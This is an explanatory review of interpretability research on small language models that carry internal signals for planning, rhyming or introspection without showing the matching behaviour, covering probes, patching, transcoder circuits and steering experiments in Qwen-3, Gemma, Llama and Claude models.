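# Circuit signals in small language models without the matching behaviour

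## What a circuit signal is and when a behaviour counts as absent

Language models are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside these networks and look for circuits. A circuit is a set of model components that researchers have shown, by intervening on them, to compute something together. A circuit signal is a measurable internal difference that researchers attribute to a circuit's components, whether or not the model's output changes. An ability is expressed behaviourally when it appears in the text a model produces under ordinary prompting and sampling.

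In several experiments, mostly from 2025 and 2026, researchers found a signal for an ability inside a model whose answers do not show that ability. The abilities include planning a word ahead of time, routing a memory, and detecting a change that an experimenter has made to the model's own activations (the numbers its components compute while it processes a text). Whether such a signal amounts to a hidden ability depends on what the measurement can establish and on how we define a missing behaviour.

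### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and adds its own output to. The stream at any layer therefore equals the original token vector plus all the outputs added so far. Because the outputs are added together, a researcher can change one and see what changes downstream.

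Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between token positions. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier position and copies over a weighted mixture of the information there. The MLP block transforms the information at each position separately and does much of the recall of facts.

After the last layer, an output matrix converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, with each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. The program running the model then picks the most likely token if the temperature is 0, or draws one at random according to these probabilities if the temperature is 1.

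The induction circuit is a well-understood example. Given the sequence A B C A B, many models predict C. In a small two-layer model, one attention head writes into each position which token came just before it, so the position of C carries the information "preceded by B". A second head, the induction head, attends from the final B to that position and raises the logit of C.

### Tools for looking inside

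A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to test what information they carry. For the sequence above, one could collect activations at the final B from thousands of similar sequences and train a probe to predict the letter that followed the first B. A probe can succeed by learning accidental patterns, so careful researchers train a second one on randomly assigned labels and report the difference in accuracy.

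The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's output layer to the residual stream at a middle layer to see which tokens already score highly there. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a twelve-layer model in which the token C enters the top twenty at layer 6 and ranks first at the end. Middle layers may store information in a format that the output layer isn't suited to decode, so a word that scores poorly under the lens may still be represented in the model.

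Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another. Suppose the second run processes A B D A B. If copying the induction head's output from that run into the first moves the prediction from C towards D, the head's output affects the answer. Ablation removes a component by setting its output to zero or an average. If C is no longer the top prediction after the head is ablated, the model depended on that head. A null result is weaker evidence, because other components can often perform the same function.

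Single neurons in an MLP block tend to respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is an auxiliary model that researchers train to imitate the block using many more units, only a few of which are active at once. Each unit, called a transcoder feature, usually has a readable meaning. For example, one might respond to "bank" when it means a lender but not when it means the side of a river. The imitation is imperfect. When researchers replaced all the MLP activity in an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder's reconstructions, the top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts. A circuit made of transcoder features therefore needs to be checked in the original model.

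A steering vector is a direction researchers add to the residual stream to push the model towards a concept or behaviour. A common way to compute one for refusal is to take the average activation over prompts the model refuses and subtract the average over prompts it complies with. Adding this vector makes refusal more likely.

### Presence, use and expression

These tools support three different claims, and much of the argument about hidden abilities comes from confusing them. Information is present if someone can decode it from the activations. The model uses the information if changing it changes later computation as predicted. The output expresses the information if the ability shows in the text.

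Presence is the easiest to establish. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which tests models on which of two things causes the other, subtracts the accuracy of the model's yes/no probabilities from the accuracy of a linear readout on the same items. A large positive difference means that the hidden state encodes an answer that the model does not output. The study counts information as encoded only if the readout reverses when the causal direction in the question reverses, and if sham and random directions stay at chance. These checks rule out a probe that relies only on the wording, but they do not show that the model uses the information. Ravichander and colleagues (2021), cited on this point in *Before the Choice* (2026), found that probes can reach high accuracy on properties that a model does not need for its task.

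Showing that a model uses a signal requires intervening on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations into sparse features and ranked them twice, once by their weight in a probe and once by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Ablating the features that appeared in both rankings flipped the output far more often than ablating an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe. Many of the probe's features, in effect, accompanied the output but did little to produce it. A failed probe also doesn't prove that a signal is absent. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 5 of the study's 72 combinations of task and model, steering changed the output although the logit lens, a trained variant of it and a two-layer probe had all failed to find the answer.

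Steering also has a limit, because it can change a model's answers through a direction that the unmodified model may not use. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) used prompts that listed several names with a task assigned to each, added distracting text, and then asked for one name's task. For 271 wrong answers from a fully trained Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, they pushed the activations from the model's answer towards the probe's. This corrected 174 of the answers, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. The later layers can clearly respond to that direction, but the experiment doesn't show whether the unmodified model ever uses it.

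### When a behaviour counts as absent

"The model does not show the ability" can mean that it fails the task, that its most likely answer never changes, or that the change is too rare for sampling to catch. The difference is easiest to see in a yes/no question. For any two tokens, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities equals the difference between their logits:

log( P(yes) / P(no) ) = logit(yes) − logit(no)

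This quantity is the log-odds of "yes", so "no" is the more likely answer when it is below zero. Suppose for simplicity that the model can answer only "yes" or "no". An intervention that adds 2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 7.4, but its visible effect on the model's answers depends almost entirely on the starting value.

| Log-odds before and after | P(yes) before | P(yes) after | Most likely answer after | Expected "yes" in 100 samples |
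|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 → +1 | 27% | 73% | yes | 73 |
| −4 → −2 | 1.8% | 12% | no | 12 |
| −10 → −8 | 0.005% | 0.03% | no | 0.03 |

The internal shift is the same in every row. In the middle row, an experimenter at temperature 0 sees "no" every time and may report that nothing happened, while one who samples a hundred answers sees about a dozen turn to "yes". In the bottom row, even a thousand samples would contain no "yes" about seven times in ten, so an experimenter would usually need the logits to see the change.

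This matters for any claim that a model has information but fails to pass it on. On trials where a model had picked the wrong candidate, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer that recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance, and took this as support for the idea that the answer was "present but not used". Ravulapalli and Chadha give a small counterexample to this kind of inference. Let the correct label be 0 or 1, and let the model's two logits be 0 and the label minus 2. The second logit is then −2 or −1, always below the first, so the model always answers 0, even though the second logit identifies the label perfectly. All the information reaches the output scores but is too weak to change the answer.

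Their data partly fit this explanation. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the correct answer ranked second in 12 of 232 errors early in training and in 43 of 193 at the end. Over the same period, the median gap between the winning logit and the correct one shrank from 2.9 to 1.6. A decoder reading the final internal state showed no detectable advantage over one reading only the candidates' logits. The samples were small, and the correct answer still ranked below second in most of the late errors, so this does not explain gaps between probes and top answers in general. But it does show that comparing a probe with the top answer cannot, by itself, locate a blockage inside the model.

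Factual recall provides an example of rarity. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and sampled 1,000 answers to each at temperature 1. They then trained a classifier on the models' hidden states to score candidate answers. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Their comparison is stricter than most because they also tested the models' token probabilities and their probability of judging an answer true. Averaged over the models, the internal score captured 40% more knowledge than the best of these external measures, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Because the classifier learned from labelled examples, the result shows that the knowledge can be extracted from the hidden states,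 but not that the models use it.

Failure at the task is the crudest of these standards, and it depends heavily on the scoring. Exact-match accuracy can stay at zero and then jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reports of suddenly emerging abilities were artefacts of such scoring. According to Barez and colleagues, this explains only some cases, since abrupt changes also appear in continuous measures and in the models' internals.

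### A historical example: modular addition

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) is the best-known demonstration that a circuit can exist before the behaviour it supports. Nanda and colleagues studied small transformers learning modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The networks soon memorise their training examples, but their accuracy on unseen examples stays near chance for a long time and then rises sharply, a phenomenon called grokking.

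The researchers first worked out the algorithm the trained network uses. It represents numbers as angles and combines them with trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. They then built measures of that algorithm's strength and applied them to earlier snapshots of the network. The circuit had been growing steadily during the long plateau in test accuracy, while the output still relied on memorised answers. Test accuracy rose when the general solution was complete, and the network then lost its memorising components.

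Later work treated the episode as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit. Varma and colleagues explained the outcome by how efficient each circuit is under weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, and used this explanation to correctly predict new effects, including networks that lose their ability to generalise. Liu and colleagues showed that the size of the initial parameters can induce or eliminate grokking, and also found grokking outside arithmetic. In related work on language models, Chen and colleagues found that attention heads specialised in syntax formed before scores on a grammar test improved. But the arithmetic experiments use tiny datasets, many passes over the same data and different weight decay from large-scale language training, and nobody has shown that their quantitative conclusions carry over to it. They also follow one network through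 its training, so they don't show whether a small, fully trained model contains an early form of what a larger one can do.

### Concept injection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, October 2025) reports the reference experiment for self-knowledge. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested the company's Claude models using concept injection, which means adding a steering vector for a known concept and asking the model whether it notices. The experimenter can check the model's answer because they know which concept they added.

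Lindsey built a vector for a word such as "bread" by asking the model to talk about that word, recording the activations just before its reply, and subtracting the average over 100 other words. In the test prompt, the speaker says they are an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model, and that half of the trials contain one. The speaker then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues through the reply. Lindsey tried 50 words, many layers and injection strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, sampling at temperature 1.

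Another Claude model graded the replies. A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injection (detection) and named the injected concept (identification), with the report coming before or together with the name. A model that named the concept first might have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on roughly 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The production models never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, describes a "sweet spot" of strength between weaker injections, which pass unnoticed, and stronger ones, which produce hallucinated or incoherent text. In one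 case, a model injected with a "dust" vector described a tiny speck as if it were physically there.

An injection could also make the model answer "yes" more often whatever the question, an effect known as yes-bias. As a control, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in affirmative replies. This is good evidence against a strong bias but weaker evidence against a small one, because the control only counted answers. A shift that clearly raises the number of "yes" answers when the log-odds of "yes" start at −4 might not change the count when they start at −10.

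A correct report does not show how the model arrived at it. In first-order leakage, the changed state alters the report directly, without any part of the model reading that state. Lindsey gives the example of a model that has begun the sentence "I am thinking about" and, under stimulation, finishes it with "love". Second-order access requires one part of the computation to read the state of another, so that the report represents that state. Asking first whether there is any injected thought makes leakage a less likely explanation, since a stronger tendency to say "bread" would not obviously make the model answer "yes". Lindsey acknowledges, however, that the experiments provide only indirect evidence of such a representation.

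The ability also depended on the model's training and on the prompt. Base models, which have not been trained as assistants, often claimed injections that had not happened and achieved no net success. When Opus 4.1 was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no explanation of the set-up, it said yes 42% of the time under injection, up from 20% without it, but only 2 replies in 50 suggested awareness of the concept. The scoring also covers only what a model reports. Lindsey notes that a model could in principle register its own state without reflecting this in its responses. Such a model would count as a failure here. This possibility is relevant to a 32-billion-parameter model that denies the injected concept when asked.

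## Planning features in Qwen-3 models that still choose the wrong word

In English, a writer must choose between "a" and "an" before writing the noun that settles the choice. A language model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" must produce "an" first. If its activations already represent "accountant" but it writes "a", it has an internal signal for planning a word without the matching behaviour. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) report something close to this in Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They studied models with 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters and also ran some behavioural tests on a 32B model.

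### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning in terms of a model's internal representation of a future token or concept. The representation must cause the model to produce that token later, with at least one other token in between (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to write a context that suits the planned token (backward planning). For example, a representation of "accountant" would have to cause both "accountant" and the "an" before it.

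Decoding a future word from the activations satisfies neither condition. A probe could predict many future outputs of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that model doesn't need to plan. Even a representation with a causal effect can fail to meet both conditions. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was, so the model has done nothing to prepare for "Austin".

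Hanna and Ameisen also tested a claim by Dong and colleagues (2025), who had trained probes to predict features of a model's upcoming text and treated the probes' success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a children's story with a sentence that introduces a new animal, and trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict which of four animals would appear. For Llama-3 8B, the probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) was 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models wrote that other animal in fewer than 10% of cases. Usually the animal did not change, so the probe had found information with little influence on the model's choice.

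### Choosing an article and a verb

The a/an dataset contains descriptions of 108 professions and 350 concrete nouns. Of these 458 items, 353 take "a" and 105 take "an". In the is/are task, a model completes a short story such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there". It has to write "is" if one animal is left or "are" otherwise, followed by the number. The is/are dataset has 360 items.

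Every model was good at the more common answers, "a" and "are". The table shows how well the models did on the less common answers and how many planning features were active when "an" was correct.

| Model | Writes "an" when correct | Writes "is" when correct | Active planning features on "an" items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | never | rarely or never | very few |
| 4B | sometimes | just below chance | many on successes, far fewer on failures |
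| 8B | more often than 4B | always | many on successes, far fewer on failures |
| 14B | over 80% of the time | always | many on both, slightly fewer on failures |

Hanna and Ameisen write in their main text that models under 14B compute the right number but pick the wrong verb. In their detailed results, however, the 8B model made no verb errors, so the boundary is lower than 14B. The two smallest models fit the description, and the 4B model fits it about half the time.

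To check that the small models could do the subtraction, the researchers supplied the verb themselves. Every model produced the right number after the correct verb. The smaller models still did so almost every time after the wrong verb, in sentences such as "there are 1 dog". The 14B and 32B models did much worse with the wrong verb because they tended to write a number that agreed with it. Poor arithmetic therefore doesn't explain the small models' wrong verb choices. But a small model could have worked out the number only after the verb was in place, so the test doesn't show that it had a plan it failed to follow.

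The same test on the a/an task gave a weaker result. The larger models produced the intended noun over 80% of the time after the correct article, and the best of them still did so 30 to 40% of the time after the wrong one.

The errors on "an" may have causes other than model size. Each a/an prompt begins with one solved example drawn at random from the dataset, and about three-quarters of the dataset takes "a". Most prompts would therefore show the model an "a" shortly before it has to choose, and a small model may simply repeat it. Training also matters, since from 1.7B upwards the base versions of these models wrote "an" correctly more often than the instruction-tuned versions in the table. On the is/are task, the instruction-tuned versions did better, and only they became reliable on "is".

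### Building and reading a feature circuit

To find out what happens inside the models, Hanna and Ameisen built a transcoder feature circuit for each item. Their transcoders have 163,840 features per layer. From the input h of an MLP block, each transcoder computes feature activations z and a predicted output:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

predicted output = W_dec z + b_dec

Here f is a simple nonlinear function, and training sets the W and b terms. Each column of W_dec is the vector that one feature adds to the residual stream when it is active.

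The researchers then replace every MLP block with its transcoder and add a correction equal to the transcoder's error on that prompt, so the altered model behaves exactly like the original on it. They also hold the attention weights and the model's internal scaling factors at their original values. This makes the input to each feature a weighted sum of earlier activations, so they can calculate exactly how much one feature directly raises another. The resulting graph runs from the prompt's tokens through the features to the logits.

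Researchers label each feature in the graph by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. In the 14B model's graph for the accountant sentence, features for accounting and for tokens beginning with "acc" feed into features that promote "an". The accounting features also respond to the topic in ordinary text, so they aren't specific to planning. The graph leaves out features' effects on attention patterns, and its correction terms have no readable meaning. Hanna and Ameisen therefore tested the features by changing them in the original model.

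### What differs between successes and failures

A program picked the planning features for these tests. Each feature had to be active at the last word of the prompt and either promote the planned word or have that word in five of its ten most activating texts.

In the table, the unreliable 4B and 8B models usually had far fewer planning features active when they wrote "a" instead of "an" than when they chose correctly, so most of their errors seem to begin with a weak plan. The 14B model's occasional errors are a better example of a signal that fails to reach the output, because nearly as many planning features were active on its failures as on its successes. However, a count doesn't measure how strongly the features were active, so the plan may have been weaker in those cases too.

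The researchers also measured how much of the total influence on the output passed through planning features. The share was small throughout, which they attribute to other features that promote "a" and "an" equally. But on "an" items, the share tended to be larger when the model chose the right word.

### Zeroing and boosting the features

Hanna and Ameisen then set a model's planning features to zero on items it had answered correctly, and raised them to five times their usual activation on items it had answered wrongly. If a feature has activation a and output vector w, zeroing it adds −a·w to the MLP block's output and boosting it adds 4a·w, so boosting changes that output four times as much.

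Zeroing the planning features made the correct article less likely on "an" items and had little effect on "a" items. Boosting them made "an" much more likely on the items the models had failed and barely affected "a" items. Boosting worked in the 4B, 8B and 14B models, with somewhat larger gains in the larger models.

A simple model of the choice accounts for this pattern. Let b be the model's general preference for "a", and s the push that the planning features give towards the correct article:

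for "an" items: log( P(an) / P(a) ) = s − b

for "a" items: log( P(a) / P(an) ) = s + b

If b is 3 and s is 1, the model gives "an" a probability of 12%. Multiplying s by five raises this to 88%. On "a" items, the model picks the right article even if s is zero, so a correct "a" is not evidence of planning. Only items that need "an", the rarer article, are a useful test.

As a control, the researchers zeroed or boosted an equal number of randomly chosen features active at the same position. Zeroing them occasionally did harm, but boosting them never helped.

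Another experiment tested whether the "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly, simply because its output vector resembles the one for "an". It changed the planning features while holding all other features at their original values. Zeroing the planning features did less damage than when the other features could change, and boosting them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the effect must therefore pass through later features, such as those that promote "an".

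The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word, in which case it would not be planning. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this is unlikely for a phrase such as "is 1 dog", where zeroing and boosting had similar effects on the verb.

### Does boosting reveal a mechanism or create one?

Setting a feature to five times its usual strength may put the model in a state that no ordinary text produces. In that state, the feature might make "an" more likely by a route the model never normally uses, in which case the experiment would have created a mechanism instead of revealing a dormant one.

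Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) raise this concern about interventions in general in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, and mention experiments that multiply features by up to 15. They found that three common methods push activations outside their natural range. The change is often harmless, because later layers may ignore it. But they showed in small artificial examples that it can also switch on a hidden pathway that happens to give the expected answer.

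*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this can happen with activation patching. One direction may vary between inputs but have no effect through the MLP block's output weights, while another would affect the output but hardly varies. Patching along the sum of the two carries the variation of the first into the second, which changes the output, even though patching along either direction alone would do almost nothing.

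Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily interventions succeed through pathways that a model doesn't normally use. In four language models, they planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, then trained an intervention to find a direction that would change the model's choice of pronoun. For the three types of pathway that caused visibly unusual activity in single units, between 81% and 100% of the intervention's successes came mainly through the planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on such activity. But in an unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the share was about 30% on a verb-agreement task when the search had to avoid the most obvious direction. These figures could be too low, because the check can miss unusual combinations of units that each stay within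 their normal range.

The risk is probably smaller in Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, because they chose features for their connection to the noun rather than searching for any direction that would produce "an". Zeroing is a gentler intervention and implicates the same features. Multiplying an inactive feature by five leaves it at zero, so boosting can only have worked where some planning features were already active.

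The random features are a weaker control because most of them have nothing to do with nouns. A stricter control would boost a feature for a noun that takes "a", such as "biologist", and check that "an" becomes less likely. Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test in Chinese, where the noun determines which measure word comes before it, much as English speakers say a "loaf" of bread. In ten sentences, they weakened the features for the planned noun and strengthened those for a noun from another sentence. The smallest model switched to the other sentence's measure word in about 20% of cases, and the largest did so in 52.2%. A general disturbance would not explain the switch to that particular word.

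The evidence indicates that the 4B and 8B models have a working path from noun to article. Zeroing shows that they use it when they succeed, and boosting shows that a stronger signal along it would often correct their errors. The behaviour is therefore unreliable in these models rather than absent. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, both the behaviour and the planning features are largely missing on this task, although the 0.6B model contains circuits for routing memories.

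### Evidence from other small models

Two other studies found a link between an upcoming noun and the article before it in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models. They asked questions whose answers need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart", and added a steering vector at the end of each question to push the model towards the other noun. The balance of "a" and "an" in the answers shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models.

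Maar and colleagues' result is compatible with the failures Hanna and Ameisen found in small models, for three reasons. Maar and colleagues counted any change in how often each article appeared, whereas Hanna and Ameisen recorded only the model's top prediction. The steering vector also supplied a plan that the model might not have formed by itself. Finally, the prompts in the steering experiment contained both "a bicycle" and "an airplane", so they favoured neither article.

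Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, examined how a model uses the noun to choose between "a" and "an". They used a Llama and a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters each and a Gemma model with 1 billion. In all three, a single direction in the token embeddings separates words that begin with a vowel sound from words that begin with a consonant sound. They found this direction using words whose spelling matches their sound, and it correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university".

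They next put an invented word into a Chinese sentence and asked the model to translate it into English. Changing the invented word only along this direction moved the model's preference from "a" to "an", although the preference for "an" was weaker. Further tests indicated that, just before writing the article, the model predicts the word that will follow it and uses that word's sound to choose between "a" and "an". In a translation, though, the noun is already in the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen's models had to work it out from a description, which may be the step that small models often fail to complete in time.

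The evidence that models plan a number before choosing "is" or "are" is less clear, even for a large model. Maar and colleagues steered Gemma3 27B from the answer "3" towards "1", but the number changed in only 9% of cases. On one prompt, steering produced "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt instead, the model never answered "1", so the steering must have changed more than the verb. Steering in the opposite direction changed the verb in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number. A model that chooses the verb without planning a number could produce that result.

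### Spanish articles and rhyming couplets

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in two other tasks. In the Spanish task, the model had to infer a noun from a description and choose "el" or "la" to go before it. Accuracy on "la", the less common answer, improved with model size but never exceeded 60%. Few planning features were active, and the active ones tended to respond to the noun's English translation, which has no grammatical gender. Zeroing or boosting them had little effect. The researchers suggest that Qwen-3 may not be good enough at Spanish for the test to work.

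The Qwen-3 models were given the first lines of 985 rhyming couplets and asked to write the second lines. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. Most of its circuit's computation seems to happen late. As the second line nears its end, some features direct attention back to the end of the first line and bring over information about the sound to match.

To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and boosted those from a different couplet. The 8B and 14B models then used the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. The rest of the second line also changed, but these changes did not help the models reach the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word and kept the steering on, the models were no more likely to complete the changed line with the new rhyme than they were to complete the original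 line with it.

In some couplets, Qwen-3 models have features that promote a particular word, such as "night", shortly before it appears. Boosting these features in ordinary stories sometimes produced a fitting phrase such as "in the night". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the continuations contained the word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to fit it.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to complete what was left. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words of the second line led towards it to some extent. Models also differ in where they hold rhyme information. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which probed for rhymes in three model families, reports that only Gemma-3-27B made causal use of this information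 at the line break.

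## Rhyme information that can be decoded but is not used

To finish a rhyming couplet, a model has to end the second line with a word that rhymes with the last word of the first. That word is in the prompt, but information about it can also reach other token positions, and the model may not use it at all of them. In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui looked for this information in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. In several models, they found rhyme information at a position that seems to play no part in choosing the rhyme.

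### A plan at the line break

One of their prompts contains the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and a model might continue "and hoped that dawn would end the night." In Gemma-3 the line break is its own token, while in Qwen3 and Llama-3 it shares a token with the comma before it. This report calls the token containing the line break the newline. It is the last token the model processes before starting the second line, so it is a natural place to choose a rhyme.

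Anthropic researchers had reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes at the newline. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarises their evidence. Features for candidate words such as "rabbit" were active at the newline, and injecting a feature for another word made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases across 25 poems.

Ma and Rui distinguish two properties of such a position, and it can have the first without the second. It holds a planning-compatible representation if a probe can predict the model's eventual rhyme word from it much better than from other positions. It is a causally active planning site if replacing its activations with those from a prompt with a different rhyme often makes the model produce the other rhyme.

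### What the probes could read

The researchers generated 1,200 couplets with Claude Sonnet 4.6, removed the second lines and let each model write its own. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the word that ended the model's line, and tested them on the other 200. Each probe used the activations at one layer and one position.

As a control, they trained similar probes on ordinary text. The rhyme word comes on average eight tokens after the newline, so the relevant control probe is the one that predicts the eighth token ahead. It did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The newline probes did far better, so the models do not carry this much information about distant words in all kinds of text.

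The researchers also compared each newline probe with a probe on the first token of the second line. The largest difference in accuracy at any layer rose from 0.11 in Gemma-3 1B to 0.38 in Gemma-3 27B. It was also clearly above zero in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but the 95% intervals included zero for models up to 8B in both families. Picking the best of dozens of layers inflates these differences somewhat. A difference near zero means only that a probe can decode the rhyme about equally well one token later, so the newline may still contain rhyme information.

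### What happened when the newline changed

For the causal test, Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts whose first lines differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". While a model processed the "fright" prompt, they replaced its activations at one position with those from the "fear" prompt. They drew 20 samples per pair and counted how often the second line rhymed with the substituted word. In one successful case, replacing the activations at the last word led the model to write "and hoped that someone would appear."

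In Gemma-3 27B, patching the last word works well in early layers but loses most of its effect around layer 30, which is about where patching the newline starts to work. At layer 33, patching the newline redirects the rhyme in 63% of samples (95% interval 48% to 78%). No other model showed this shift from the last word to the newline. The table gives the results for some of the models when the researchers replaced the activations at all layers at once.

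| Model | Newline probe clearly better than the next token's? | Rhyme redirected by patching the last word | Rhyme redirected by patching the newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | no | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | no | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | no | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | yes | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 1B | no | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | yes | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 1B | yes | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | yes | 78% | 0% |
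| Gemma-3 12B | yes | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | yes | 85% | 67% |

Among the smaller models, Gemma-3 1B and 4B are the clearest examples of rhyme information that can be decoded but is not used. A probe decodes the rhyme better at the newline than just after it, but replacing the newline's activations has almost no effect. The small Qwen3 and Llama-3 models are weaker examples because probing at the newline has no clear advantage in them.

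All of these rates come from the same five prompt pairs. At layer 33 of Gemma-3 27B, the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The interval around 63% accounts for this variation but may still be too narrow, because it is based on only five pairs. The difference between 67% and a few percent is too large for this uncertainty to explain, but the smaller differences between models are not reliable. A separate steering experiment with ten groups of rhymes supports the main contrast. Steering at the newline produced the target rhyme 85% to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3 27B and had no clear effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama-3.1 70B.

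### Five heads that carry the rhyme

Ma and Rui traced the handoff in Gemma-3 27B to a few attention heads. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attends from the newline to the last word of the first line. Three heads attend almost exclusively to that word. Patching any single head, or the top three together, had no measurable effect, but patching the top five redirected the rhyme in 46% of samples.

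A stricter version of the test isolated the route from the last word through these heads. The researchers first ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's activations replaced and recorded the five heads' outputs at the newline. They then ran the unaltered prompt and inserted only those outputs. This redirected the rhyme in 57% of samples, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing the newline's whole residual stream at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did the MLP blocks at the newline.

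These heads can therefore carry a rhyme to the newline, and later layers can act on it. However, Maar and colleagues found that the same model still rhymed well when they blocked attention to either the newline or the last word, and failed only when they blocked both. Gemma-3 27B thus seems able to get the rhyme from either position.

### Copying without a reader

In the other models, the newline signal may be a by-product of attention. Heads at the newline attend to recent words and copy information from them, including the identity or sound of "fright". A probe trained on a thousand couplets can learn that lines ending in that sound tend to be followed by lines ending in "night" or "light". The probe would then predict the rhyme correctly even if no later component used that information from the newline.

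The model doesn't need the copy, because tokens in the second line can attend directly to "fright", as Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3.

Jacopin found more direct evidence of an unused copy of rhyme information in Gemma 2 2B. He took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, replaced the newline's activations at every layer with those from the other poem, and let the model write the fourth line. The rhyme switched to the other poem's in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance. The test could have detected a switch rate of about 1.4%. Yet the newline activations differed between the two poems, so they contained information about which word had ended the third line.

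Lines opened with the word from the other poem 33 times with the patch and 4 times without it. In a stronger intervention, Jacopin added a feature for "around" at the newline. The model then began 703 of 720 lines with that word but did not shift towards rhymes for it. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the poem's original rhyme. Information at the newline can therefore affect the next word without affecting the rhyme several words later.

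The two patching experiments do not rule out that these models sometimes use the newline for rhyming. The patch leaves the original last word in place, and the results show that the rhyme follows that word when it conflicts with the newline. A model might still use the newline if it could not attend to the last word, but nobody has reported that test for the small models.

### Why a good probe is weak evidence of use

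Researchers had doubts about probes before they began studying rhyme planning. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the comparison with randomly assigned labels, which they called a control task. Suppose a probe has to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. In the matching control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 labels at random and keeps it in every sentence. The network cannot have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label.

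They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. On activations from ELMo, an earlier language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the second could have achieved most of its score by memorising words.

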